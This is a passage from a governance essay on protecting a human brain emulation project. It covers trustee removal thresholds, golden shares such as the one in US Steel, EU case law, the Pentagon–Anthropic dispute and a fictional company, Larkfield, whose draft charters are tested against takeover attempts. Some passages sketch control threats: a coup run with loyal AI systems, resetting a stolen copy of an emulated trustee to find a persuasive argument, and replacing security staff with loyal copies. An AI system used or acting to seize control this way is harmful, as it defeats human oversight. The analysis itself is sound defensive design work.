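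The account of OpenAI is less convincing. The directors complained more about Altman's honesty than about safety. The two researchers whose departures Fried and Reiter emphasise, Sutskever and Murati, had both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and left months later. The dismissal may have made OpenAI less safe, as Fried and Reiter suggest, but we cannot know how safe it would have been if the board had done nothing.

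Nor were OpenAI's directors as secure as the paper's term "fully insulated" implies, since most of them were gone within five days.

#### Do investors and staff always win?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts the opposite. As Fried and Reiter summarise it, the note argues that employees with shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders", will care more about profit than the mission, and concludes that a drift towards profit may be inevitable. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, wrote after OpenAI's crisis that even creative structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive in companies that need so much cash.

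OpenAI fits this prediction well, since its staff were waiting to sell shares when they threatened to leave. Ben & Jerry's fits it less well. It was a wholly owned subsidiary with no shares of its own for employees to sell, and some of them walked out in protest in March 2025 when the chief executive, who supported the company's activism, lost his job. Unilever said he had resigned. An emulation project could therefore keep more of its staff on the guardians' side by paying fixed bonuses for scientific results instead of giving them shares.

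The two views can be reconciled. In both crises, the guardians lost to people who controlled the money, the staff or the assets, as Tallarita would expect. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may start a fight they will lose.

Guardians who do too little are a greater danger to an emulation project than guardians who do too much. Wrongly refusing to license a template loses the project money and perhaps years of work, but wrongly licensing one may let copies spread beyond anyone's control. Investors are poor judges of wrongful licensing because they may profit from it, and for the same reason they may be happy to keep trustees whom an executive has captured. They are more useful as a check on trustees who are bankrupting the project for no good reason. Bankruptcy could leave the templates with the project's creditors.

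### The arithmetic of removal

If removing the guardians requires 85 percent of the votes, any shareholder with more than 15 percent can block it. With a 75 percent threshold, blocking requires more than 25 percent. A lower threshold therefore makes the guardians easier to remove and a blocking stake more expensive to buy.

The last column of this table covers the case where one group, such as a project's founders, holds 50.1 percent of the votes and wants to remove the guardians.

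| Votes needed for removal | Votes needed to block it | Support the 50.1% group needs from the other votes |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 50% | None |
| Two-thirds | More than 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 75% | More than 25% | 49.9% |
| 85% | More than 15% | 69.9% |

While a group that size supports the guardians, nobody else can remove them at any of these thresholds. But if the group turns against them, it needs to persuade only about half of the other voters to reach 75 percent, so a 75 percent rule protects the guardians much less than it seems to.

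The charter could exclude the group's votes. Holders of the remaining 49.9 percent would then decide, and an investor with just over 7.5 percent of all the votes could block an 85 percent majority. That investor might be a cloud company that likes the current trustees because they approve its contracts. A 75 percent threshold would raise the blocking stake to about 12.5 percent.

The charter also has to say whether the percentage is of all eligible votes or only of votes cast. Suppose the holders of a fifth of the votes never vote. If removal requires 85 percent of all eligible votes, it is impossible even if every other shareholder wants it. If it requires 85 percent of votes cast, removal is possible, but anyone with more than 12 percent of all eligible votes can block it.

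Fundraising can also remove the guardians' protection without any change to the removal clause. An ally of the guardians with 20 percent of the votes can block a removal that requires an 85 percent majority. If the company sells 20 percent of itself in new voting shares, the ally's stake falls to 16 percent. A second round of the same size reduces it to 12.8 percent, which is too little to block the removal.

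### Dismiss the trustee but keep the office

Investors have more reason to remove guardians if they can replace them with friendlier ones or abolish their powers. The 85 percent vote at Anthropic, for example, would end the trust itself. An emulation charter could let shareholders dismiss a person without giving them either of those rewards:

1. An enforcer can ask the court at any time to remove a trustee for misconduct, incapacity or a conflict of interest, and to suspend the trustee until it decides.
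2. Shareholders can dismiss one trustee in any 12 months without giving a reason. This takes 75 percent of all votes, leaving out those of founders, executives and major suppliers, in two ballots six months apart.
3. Whoever chose the dismissed trustee chooses the replacement, and the project pays the dismissed trustee until the term would have ended.
4. No shareholder vote can end the trust or shorten the list of protected decisions.

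Shareholders could still dismiss one trustee after another until the rest gave in. That would be slow and very public, and they would never know whether the next trustee would be more agreeable. The drawback is that shareholders would need at least two years to replace a reckless majority of the five trustees, so the enforcers and the court would have to deal with emergencies.

Investors may want more than this before they pay for the human stage. Gioino quotes Fried's view that other companies might copy Anthropic's arrangement if it works for 10 or 15 years. By then an emulation project should know whether investors have ever used such a clause, and what guardians did to avoid it. The project could compromise on the threshold if necessary, but it should keep the third and fourth rules.

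### Choosing the trustees

#### Who appoints them

The guardians at Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have all chosen their own successors. This keeps investors out and lets trustees pass on what they have learned. But if somebody gains control of three of five trustees, those three can keep choosing people like themselves. The group's views can also change without anyone planning it. Ben & Jerry's first independent directors had served on its old board, and Fried and Reiter doubt that anybody in 2000 imagined those directors' successors fighting Unilever over the West Bank.

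Outside bodies can break this chain, but they have weaknesses too. A university, for example, may know little about the project, want research money from it, or choose carelessly because it has nothing at stake. Over a century, it may also change radically or close.

A mixture of appointers is safer. Two outside institutions in different countries could each choose one trustee, donors' families could choose one, and the trustees could choose the other two. Until the project has a donor, a third institution could fill the families' seat. No single appointer would control a majority. The deed should name a substitute for each institution and let the enforcers reject any nominee with a financial interest in the project.

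#### How long they serve

With five trustees on one-year terms, a majority can change within a year. If they serve five-year terms and one term ends each year, changing the majority takes three appointments over at least two years, for instance in January 2040, 2041 and 2042. The first five trustees would need terms of one, two, three, four and five years to start the cycle.

Deaths, resignations and the dismissal rule above can speed this up. Three seats would change hands in a year if, for example, one term ended in January 2040, shareholders dismissed a trustee that summer, and another term ended the next January. Shareholders should therefore have no say in who replaces a trustee they dismiss.

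Short terms do not guarantee turnover either. Ben & Jerry's independent directors served one-year terms, but their colleagues could keep reappointing them, and three had served long enough for Magnum's nine-year limit to remove them. An emulation project should set a limit of two five-year terms from the start, which would also give a future owner less of an excuse to impose its own.

#### Pay, staff and information

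In 2022 the directors of Ben & Jerry's accused Unilever of withholding their pay during the first lawsuit. Trustees' salaries should come from a fund the company cannot freeze, and should not rise with profits or the share price. They should be high enough that a trustee without private wealth can afford to refuse a deal.

Besides the engineers proposed earlier, the trustees need an accountant and a lawyer who do not report to the chief executive. Ben & Jerry's directors had to go to a television network to contradict their own company, so the trustees should have their own website and the right to publish their reasons for a decision.

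Anthropic's trust has a right to five days' notice of some major transactions, according to Fried and Reiter. That is very little time to find out who would control a template after a complicated licence deal. The charter should require that trustees get 30 days' notice of any protected decision, along with the full contracts, and should treat their silence as a refusal.

### Who can sue

A trustee who approves everything may never give shareholders a reason to complain, so someone else must be able to sue. For a nonprofit parent, that is mainly the state attorney general. Tallarita has argued that these offices are too busy and understaffed to police directors well. In a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue. If the company is not listed, they need at least 2 percent of its shares, and investors with that much money at stake will seldom sue a company for making too much profit.

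A purpose trust depends on its enforcers, so the two proposed earlier should be able to demand documents, sue trustees for neglect and ask the court to replace them. An enforcer may become friendly with the trustees over the years, so donors' families should be able to sue as well. A custodian should also be able to sue on behalf of the emulations, which may have no legal standing of their own.

Guardians who do their job may also need a court's help, and Ben & Jerry's directors had less access to one than they thought. On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in their second lawsuit and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) explains that neither the directors nor the foundation could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors.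 The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

*Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (Inklebarger, 2026) quotes the judge's view that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include the right to sue in the company's name. The directors were responsible for the company's mission but could not use its legal rights to defend that mission against its owner. An emulation charter should explicitly allow the trustees to sue in the company's name and give them a legal fund for this.

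Even with a clear right to sue, trustees may reach court too late to stop a transfer. Ben & Jerry's directors sued after Unilever had transferred the Israeli business, and once a template has been copied, a court cannot make people forget what they learned from it. If nobody can move a template without the trustees' encryption keys, it cannot be transferred while the trustees are asking a judge to intervene.

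### An emulated trustee

A project that succeeds may eventually want an emulation among its trustees. The emulation could explain what being copied or paused is like, and might notice mistreatment that human trustees would miss. It could also remember the founders' intentions a century later. But a trustee has to be a legal person, so an emulation that counts as property could only advise the trustees. If the law changes, the ordinary rules for trustees will need several additions.

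Term limits would matter much more for emulated trustees, because an emulation need never retire or die. The limit should apply to the template, so that a trustee who has served ten years cannot return as a fresh copy. It should also count the time the emulation experiences, so that a trustee running at five times natural speed would reach a ten-year limit in two calendar years. If a human trustee agrees to a destructive scan, the seat becomes vacant when the trustee dies. The emulation would need a new appointment, and the human's years in office would count towards its limit.

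All copies of one person should share a single seat. Otherwise, someone who won over one trustee could fill most of the seats with copies of that trustee, who would probably agree. At first, only one of the five trustees should be an emulation, since nobody yet knows how such a trustee might fail.

The trustee's template would need unusual protection. An executive with a stolen copy could try different arguments for a proposal on it, resetting it after each refusal, until one worked, and then present only that argument to the real trustee. The custodian should therefore keep every copy of the template away from the company and its hosts, and run the trustee on a separate machine. A vote should count only if the custodian first certifies that nobody has altered, reset or paused the trustee since the previous vote.

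Removal would also have to mean losing only the seat. An emulated trustee, like an emulated employee, might have no other hardware to run on. If it expected to be deleted after dismissal, anyone who threatened to remove it would also be threatening its life. The project should therefore set aside money to keep the trustee running after it leaves office. If the project cannot afford that, it should appoint a human.

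## Deciding whether a government gets a golden share

The trustees can refuse to send a template abroad, but they may misjudge the deal or be under someone else's control. A golden share would give a government a second veto over the transfer. But officials who wanted the templates for themselves could also use the share to seek more control over the project. The drafter needs to know how narrow such a share can be, and what a government could do without one.

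### How a golden share works

The drafter of a golden share has to list the decisions it can block and settle who uses the veto, whether that person must give reasons, whether a court can review those reasons, and when the veto ends. The American government's golden share in US Steel shows how much these details matter.

In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel offered to buy US Steel for $55 a share. American law lets the president block a foreign takeover that threatens national security, and President Biden blocked this one. President Trump allowed it in June 2025, after the companies signed a national security agreement that gave the government a golden share. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, calls this the first golden share the federal government has held.

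Nippon Steel's agreement with the US government is not public, so Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents*, a law firm's briefing, relies on the companies' summary. The government can appoint one independent director. It can also veto closing or idling existing plants, moving jobs abroad, moving the headquarters, buying competing businesses, and cutting the $11 billion that Nippon promised to invest. According to a memo by Cravath, another law firm, the holder gets no economic benefit from the share and cannot sell or transfer it.

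PublicSource reports from company filings that Trump, or someone he designates, controls the vetoes at U.S. Steel while he is president. Under any other president, control passes to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (2025), Trump wrote, "I, President Donald J. Trump, hold the Class G Preferred Stock". An emulation project should never attach a veto to a named person, because that person can use it without persuading a department, and an emulation of them might later claim the share.

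Courts have little room to intervene because they cannot review the president's finding that a takeover threatens national security. They can review the terms of an agreement, but the president has already defined the threat those terms must address. The *Harvard Law Review* comment notes that companies can still object to unfair procedure, because an appeals court held in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) that they must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it.

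Nippon wanted the government's powers to end after three or four years. The Daily Upside's *US Flexes Golden Share in Nippon Merger with US Steel* reports that officials refused, and the share is perpetual.

#### The Granite City plant

In early September 2025 US Steel said it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, in November. Fortune (2025), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the company's chief executive and said he would not allow the change and that Trump would use the golden share. US Steel reversed the decision within days.

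The White House later said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", according to the Associated Press story *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (WTTW News, 2025). US Steel would not discuss this. The *Harvard Law Review* comment treats the episode as a veto that saved 800 jobs, but the company had promised not to lay off those workers or cut their pay.

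If the White House's account is right, a phone call was enough. Nobody had to publish reasons, and there was no formal decision to challenge in court. A charter that requires reasons only for a formal veto would not cover this kind of pressure.

The share has gaps too. It never expires, but its protection for Granite City ends in 2027 and its protection for other plants ends in 2035. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article, points out that US Steel can still move jobs to non-union plants in America, which the union had feared most. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thinks the share gives the union some leverage but calls it "a wild card" under a president who is not committed to unions. WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026) reports that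 the union reached a tentative contract in November 2026 that includes $4.5 billion of investment at union-represented sites. That protects those sites more directly than the president's veto does.

### Britain, Brazil, China and Intel

Britain kept golden shares in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s and 1990s. The Independent's *Court orders Government to abandon golden share in BAA* counts 24 besides the one in BAA, the airports company. The shares let ministers block foreign takeovers and asset sales and control the nationality of directors, but ministers could choose not to use them. When Ford wanted to buy the carmaker Jaguar in 1989, the government waived its share about a year before it was due to expire, and the sale went ahead. Guardians therefore cannot rely on a government's veto to block a sale, because the government may approve of the buyer.

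Brazil's golden share in the aircraft maker Embraer lets it veto changes of control and decisions about military programmes. In 2018 Boeing agreed to buy 80 percent of Embraer's commercial jet business, while Embraer kept its main defence business. The government approved the deal in January 2019, and Boeing abandoned it in 2020 for reasons unrelated to the golden share. Brazil never formally vetoed the deal, but its power to do so gave the companies good reason to design it around the subjects the veto covered.

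In China, state-backed investors have bought stakes of about 1 percent in subsidiaries of technology companies, with the right to appoint a director. In 2021 one of them bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and filled one of its three board seats. ByteDance, which then owned TikTok worldwide, said the stake had no effect on its business outside China. Outsiders find this kind of influence hard to measure because a director can discourage plans in private before the company commits to them, so a record of formal vetoes would reveal very little. In an emulation project, a state director might also learn where the templates were and who held the keys. The government should therefore have no board seat, not even a non-voting one.

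The American government's stake in Intel is an economic holding. In August 2025 the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker, largely in exchange for grants Intel was already due to receive. It got no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also got the right to buy another 5 percent at a fixed price if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-making business. That right makes such a sale more expensive for other shareholders but does not block it.

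A stake like this would suit an emulation project badly. The government would profit when the company ran more copies, and it would have promised to vote for whatever the board proposed, including a charter amendment that weakened the trustees.

### The European Court's tests

The European Court of Justice has examined golden shares more thoroughly than any American court. Its cases concern the free movement of capital, a rule of European Union law that protects cross-border investment. A government veto can breach this rule by discouraging investors, even if officials treat them all alike. To justify the veto, the state must show that it serves an important public interest such as security, goes no further than that interest requires, and does not discriminate by nationality. Companies must also know the criteria in advance and be able to challenge a decision in court.

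| Case | What the state could do | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, 2002 | Limit foreign holdings in privatised companies; approve any stake above 10% | Unlawful | Discrimination, and no acceptable justification |
| France, Elf-Aquitaine, 2002 | Approve large holdings; oppose transfers of stakes in four foreign subsidiaries | Unlawful | No criteria beyond "the national interest" |
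| Belgium, two gas and pipeline companies, 2002 | Oppose transfers of strategic assets and some related decisions | Lawful | Narrow subject, short deadlines, reasons and court review |
| Spain, five companies, 2003 | Approve mergers, break-ups and some sales | Unlawful | Very broad discretion |
| Britain, BAA, 2003 | Approve closure or the sale of an airport; nobody could hold over 15% of voting shares | Unlawful | Britain offered no public-interest justification |
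| Germany, Volkswagen, 2007 | Fill reserved board seats; block decisions with 20% of votes, while a 20% cap limited other holders | Unlawful | More influence than the state's shares justified |

#### Why the Belgian share survived

Under the Belgian decrees quoted in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002), a company had to notify the energy minister before it sold its pipelines, pledged them to a lender or changed their use. The minister then had 21 days to oppose the plan. The company did not need approval and could go ahead if the minister did nothing.

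The minister could also appoint two non-voting representatives to the board. If they thought a decision conflicted with energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, and the minister had eight working days to act. A company that had invited them to the meeting would therefore wait at most 12 working days.

The Belgian government could not stop anyone from buying the companies' shares, as Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering's *EU Corporate Law Developments Newsletter* (2002) explains. The government could still protect the pipelines, whoever owned the companies. Belgium also told the court that the minister had to give reasons, which judges could review, and the European Commission did not dispute this.

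Under France's share, the minister could also oppose transfers of certain assets without a system of prior approval. The court still rejected the share because nothing limited the minister's discretion. So a power to oppose deals, instead of a prior approval requirement, was not enough by itself to make the share acceptable.

The Belgian wording wasn't precise either, since the minister could object if a transfer "adversely affects the national interest in the energy sector". Limiting the test to the energy sector helped, but the list of assets, the deadlines and the courts probably did more to restrain the minister. Belgium told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used these powers, so the case shows only how the share looked on paper, not how ministers behaved with it.

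#### What the failures mean for a drafter

Putting a veto in a company's articles does not necessarily protect it from legal challenge. Britain argued that private company law governed its golden share in BAA, but the European Court of Justice rejected this (*The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules*, 2003). An emulation project that freely offered a government a share might have a better argument than Britain did, because the British government had privatised BAA with the share in place, but it would be risky for a European drafter to rely on that.

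An expiry date does not make a badly written golden share lawful either. Spain's powers were due to last ten years. Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo, who advised the European Court of Justice, thought they were much like Belgium's and that the time limit counted in their favour (European Court of Justice's *The Advocate General proposes that the Court of Justice should dismiss* (2003)), but the judges disagreed.

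The Volkswagen case shows that two rights can have a greater effect in combination than separately. In 2013 the court let Germany keep the 20 percent blocking minority after it had repealed the voting cap and the reserved board seats. According to Jim Hamilton's blog (2013), the court's earlier judgment had objected to the blocking minority only in combination with the cap. Lower Saxony, which held a fifth of the votes, therefore kept a veto over strategic decisions. An emulation project should likewise consider a golden share together with all the government's other sources of influence, including research contracts, loans, and perhaps ownership of the building that houses the computers.

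Portugal's case creates a problem for any veto over sales to foreign buyers, because a German project that let its government block every non-German buyer would discriminate against buyers from other EU countries. Following Belgium and protecting particular assets would be safer. The veto could apply, regardless of the buyer's nationality, when an emulation would move beyond the reach of courts that can enforce the charter.

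These tests do not bind the United States, and they no longer bind Britain, which has left the EU. Even within the EU, Davies saw little chance of the Commission challenging golden shares in defence companies such as Rolls-Royce, and a government might put emulation in the same category. The tests are still useful to drafters anywhere, because each removes a way for an official to use a veto for an unrelated purpose.

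### Proposals for state stakes in AI

The Trump administration bought stakes in several private companies in 2025, and the *New York Times* put the total at "$10 Billion and Counting" in a November headline. After the Intel deal, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that similar deals would probably follow, perhaps in other industries. In November, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres, and suggested that governments might instead build and own AI infrastructure and keep the gains. Both ideas are mainly about public money and who profits from it, which are different questions from those a veto raises.

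The *Harvard Law Review* comment makes the best case for giving a government a golden share. Ordinary security agreements fix in advance what a company may do, and those rules may not suit later conditions. A golden share lets officials consider each decision when it arises, and lets the company try to persuade them. It also gives the company a duty to put the national interest ahead of its own. The comment adds that a company has to consent to the share. Case-by-case review would be attractive for brain emulation because nobody can predict which transfers will be dangerous in forty years.

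But consent means less when a takeover worth billions depends on it. The flexibility also gives the government the kind of broad discretion that the European Court of Justice rejected in cases against France and Spain. Labour specialists quoted by Portside expect that US Steel will have more trouble adjusting its investments because the government has to review so many decisions.

Another objection is that a head of government is among the people best placed to attempt the kind of coup described earlier, with loyal AI systems in place of soldiers and officials, and a golden share could give that person access to templates. A government that earned money from running copies would also have less reason to regulate them strictly.

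On balance, there is a reasonable case for a government veto over sending human emulations abroad, but a poor one for government ownership or a general right to direct the company. An American project should also be cautious about taking foreign money. The US government got its golden share in US Steel because it could block a foreign takeover, and a large foreign investment in an emulation project could give the government the same opportunity.

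### What a government can do without a share

#### Orders, seizures and new laws

The Defense Production Act has long let American presidents require companies to accept government contracts and fulfil them before other work. A president could argue that emulations, or the computers they run on, were necessary for defence. The company might dispute whether the law covered the work, but it could not use its charter as grounds to refuse. The government can also use export controls to restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad without owning a share in the company.

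A government's power to seize a company has legal limits. In 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority from Congress to do it. But Congress can grant that authority, and the Constitution then requires only fair compensation. A trust forced to sell its shares to the government would be paid for them but would lose its say over the emulations.

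A parliament can override a company's owners in a single day. On 12 April 2025 Britain's Parliament passed a law that let ministers direct how steel companies used their plants, so that they could keep British Steel's blast furnaces at Scunthorpe running. The Chinese owner, Jingye, kept its shares but could no longer decide to close the furnaces. No clause in the company's articles could have prevented this. An emulation project's guardians could lose control of its decisions just as quickly.

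#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how a government can apply pressure through its spending. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

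After the talks failed, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in March 2026. Trump banned its products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. During the dispute, officials also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get Anthropic's models on the government's terms.

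Anthropic sued in two courts, which ruled differently. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that it was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority considered it reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report. That designation restricts the military's use of Claude, and contractors' use of it in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic said it was considering whether to ask the full court to review the decision.

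Anthropic kept its two restrictions, the government did not take its models, and the company's November listing still went ahead. So a company can refuse a defence ministry and survive. But Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and few emulation projects could afford that. The Long-Term Benefit Trust did not affect the court outcome, because the dispute was about what the government may buy and whom it may exclude.

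The order to contractors matters especially for emulation. Large cloud companies do a great deal of military work, so if the order had stood, Anthropic might have lost its computers as well as its customers. An emulation project should have at least one host with no military contracts, because under a similar order it may have nowhere else to run its copies.

The majority's reasoning may be the greater problem. Judge Gregory Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The charter recommended here lets guardians pause the machines, so a defence ministry that relied on emulated staff could use the same reasoning to call the guardians a security risk. The project can avoid this by refusing to supply armed forces, which is already a protected decision, or by ensuring that no ministry depends on copies that the guardians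 might pause.

### A narrow golden share for an emulation project

Because governments can already restrict exports and foreign takeovers, a project does not need to volunteer a golden share. It might still offer one to a government that asks for something broader, or to reassure the public before the first human scan. The drafter should keep a text ready, since a project that is short of money or waiting for a permit will be in a poor position to negotiate. This draft would need changes to fit local law:

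> 1. The Company issues one Class S share to [named public office]. It carries no dividend, no vote for directors or trustees and no claim on the Company's assets. No individual may hold it, and the office may not transfer it.
> 2. The Company must give the office 30 days' notice before it sends a human emulation outside [home jurisdiction], or gives anyone outside it control of one through a sale, licence, merger or remote access.
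> 3. The office may object within 21 days. It must publish reasons showing a genuine and serious threat to public security that conditions on the transaction could not remove. The transaction may not proceed during those 21 days. If the office does not object in time, its veto over that transaction ends.
> 4. The Company, the trustees, an enforcer or the emulations' custodian may challenge an objection in [named court]. The objection lapses after six months unless the court has upheld it.
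> 5. The share gives no right to hold, inspect, copy, run, alter or instruct an emulation, to obtain encryption keys, or to exclusive or priority use. The office may not demand any of these in return for not objecting.
> 6. The trustees may keep encrypted backups abroad without notice if nobody can run them without the trustees' keys.
> 7. The Company must give the enforcers a record of every official request about a transaction covered by paragraph 2, and publish it within 30 days.
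> 8. The share lapses ten years after issue. The trustees may renew it only with the court's approval.

The project should issue the share when it is about to make its first human emulation. If it issued the share today, the ten years would probably run out before there was anything to protect.

A licence needs the trustees' approval, but the office can only stop it by objecting in time. Suppose a foreign hospital asks for a licence to run one emulation, and the company notifies both on 1 March. The office loses its veto if it has not objected by 22 March. The trustees have until 31 March to approve the licence, which fails if they do nothing. The government can therefore block a deal, but it cannot approve one that the trustees have rejected.

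The waiting period in paragraph 3 is slightly stricter than Belgium's 21-day procedure, which did not suspend a transfer. Suspension matters more here because a template can be sent to another country within minutes, while a pipeline stays in place during a legal dispute. The European Court accepted suspension in the Belgian rules on board decisions, but for a shorter time, so a European drafter might have to reduce the 21 days.

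The draft leaves out software, scanners and scientific results. If it covered them, the office could stop the project from publishing its methods, because publication sends them abroad. The office could then keep the technology in one country and perhaps under one government. Trustees already have to consent to publication, and export law may also apply. But leaving these things out means a foreign company could buy the tools and make its own emulations, and the office would have no say.

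A government is more likely to resist paragraph 6 than any other. Without it, the government could use a veto over transfers abroad to keep every template in the country, even if the trustees had come to fear that government. Officials may reasonably answer that a foreign state could steal the backups. Strong encryption would reduce that risk, but nobody can guarantee that today's methods will still be secure in fifty years, so the trustees would have to re-encrypt the files and destroy the old copies as methods improved.

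### A government bent on control

This share would restrain a government that obeys its courts and wants to avoid embarrassment, but one determined to get the templates would use its other powers. It could threaten to cancel the hosts' contracts or offer the chief executive a permit in return for access. Paragraph 5 forbids the office from bargaining with its veto but does not bind the rest of the state. A secrecy order could also stop the company from publishing the record that paragraph 7 requires.

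Officials could put pressure on trustees personally, but the project can make this less useful by dividing the encryption keys. For example, five people could each hold part of a key, with any three parts enough to unlock a template and no more than two holders in any one country. A government that imprisoned both keyholders in its country still couldn't open the stored files without help from abroad, which a friendly government might give.

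Dividing the keys protects only stored files, so soldiers who seized the building while an emulation was running might be able to copy it from the computer's memory. If someone broke in, the machines could encrypt and save each emulation, then clear the memory. That would pause the emulations without their agreement, perhaps for years. But if they are persons, deleting them to keep them from the state would be much worse. The guardians should ask each emulation in advance which it would prefer.

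A government could also change the law that makes the trustees the owners, or replace the judges who interpret it. Donors' families and foreign institutions could protest, and the backups might survive, but neither would free a copy that the government was already running.

Guardians have the most power before any human template exists. If they see ministers weakening the courts or demanding secret access, they can refuse consent to the first scan, and there will be no template to seize. The state might still take the scanners, hire the staff and try to finish the work itself, but it would need time, a willing or coerced donor, and scientists prepared to help.

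## Testing a draft charter against attempts to take control

A drafter can find many of a charter's weaknesses before anyone signs it by working out what each party could do in a dispute. The example here is Larkfield, a fictional emulation company. Every figure in the example is invented, including its charters' deadlines and costs, unless it is credited to a source.

Larkfield is a Delaware public benefit corporation with a seven-seat board that includes its chief executive. It has made two human templates and rents all its computers from one supplier in the same country. Investors have promised the $10 billion it needs, to be paid in five yearly instalments. They will pay the second only if the emulations pass an outside test four months from now.

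| Larkfield today | Invented figure |
|---|---|
| Cash left from the first instalment | $390 million |
| Monthly spending | $50 million on computers, $40 million on everything else |
| Copies running | 10, at natural speed and $5 million a month each |
| Human staff | 200, including 25 in security, finance and the control room |
| Notice the supplier must give | 3 months |
| Time needed to move to a new supplier | 9 months |
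| Shareholders' votes under charters C and D | Investors 45%, founders 25%, supplier 20%, staff 10% |

### Four charters

All four charters use the list of ten protected decisions. Charters B and C copy some weak points from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a more careful draft of either could do better.

**Charter A: a purpose trust holds all the votes**

> 1. The trust holds every voting share. Investors hold non-voting shares, which never gain votes.
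> 2. Five trustees elect and remove all seven directors. One trustee's term ends each year, and the trustees choose their own successors.
> 3. The company needs the consent of three trustees for any protected decision.
> 4. One enforcer, chosen by the founders, can take the trustees to court.

**Charter B: a nonprofit parent appoints every director**

> A charity holds one special share, which lets it elect and remove all seven of the company's directors. Investors vote only on mergers and sales of the business. The charity has nine directors, who choose their own successors. Five of them, including the chief executive, also sit on the company's board. The company needs the consent of five of the charity's directors for any protected decision. The state attorney general supervises the charity.

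**Charter C: independent trustees elect four of the seven directors**

In the draft charter, five trustees hold one share that elects and removes four directors. Shareholders elect the other three, including the chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The board takes protected decisions by majority vote after giving the trustees five days' notice, and the chief executive breaks ties. Shareholders with 85 percent of all votes can remove the trustees and cancel their share at a meeting called with 30 days' notice.

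**Charter D: charter C plus a narrow golden share**

> Charter C applies in full. A public office has 21 days to object when the company proposes to send a human emulation abroad or give a foreign party control of one. The office has no board seat, no encryption keys and no right to use an emulation.

### Six attempts

#### The supplier withholds its computers

The supplier gives notice that it will cut Larkfield off unless it receives an exclusive licence to run both templates. Granting the licence is a protected decision, so it needs the approval of three trustees under charter A, five of the charity's directors under B, or a majority of the company's board under C and D. In each case the guardians, or the directors they elected, can refuse.

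Larkfield spends $270 million during the three-month notice period, which leaves $120 million. It then spends $40 million a month without computers, so the money runs out at the end of month six, three months before a new supplier could be ready. The copies also stop running after month three and miss their test, so the investors do not have to pay the second instalment.

The guardians therefore need another $120 million. Investors who have already paid $2 billion might lend it to protect their money, but they could ask for a weaker veto in return. Unless someone lends on better terms, all four charters fail in about six months, even though the guardians never lose a vote. An outsider could see the danger in advance if Larkfield's accounts showed that it had only one supplier and too little cash to switch to another.

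#### The chief executive and 90 percent of the staff threaten to leave

The guardians dismiss the chief executive for hiding a test. The next day, 180 of the 200 human employees threaten to join the supplier unless the guardians reinstate the chief executive and resign.

Charter A delays the chief executive but does not save the project. Only the trustees have votes, and they can refuse. If the staff leave, the 20 people who remain can store the templates safely, but research stops. The supplier hosts the files and would employ the people who know the passwords, so the trustees must change the passwords before they announce the dismissal.

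Charter B may fail within days. The four directors who sit only on the charity's board could join one of the shared directors to dismiss the chief executive by five votes to four. If that shared director then changed their mind, the board would vote five to four to reinstate the chief executive.

Under charters C and D, founders, investors and staff together have 80 percent of the votes, so they need the supplier's 20 percent to remove the trustees. The supplier could ask for exclusive access in return for its support. If the others agree, the four groups can remove the trustees in 30 days. The golden share doesn't prevent this, because no emulation leaves the country.

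Outsiders might first notice the supplier advertising for emulation engineers, or Larkfield's heads of security and finance resigning close together. Some companies try to make leaving less attractive. According to Rijo, employees lose Anthropic's new voting stock if they join a rival. The stock has no economic value, so the rule keeps a rival's employees from voting but gives nobody a financial reason to stay.

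#### The chief executive replaces staff with copies

After Larkfield receives the second instalment, the chief executive replaces one person every two weeks with a copy of a loyal template. Filling all 25 sensitive posts this way would take 50 weeks, and running the copies would cost about $750 million in that first year. The chief executive starts with the six people who hold passwords and watch the security logs, and so could control the machines in 12 weeks.

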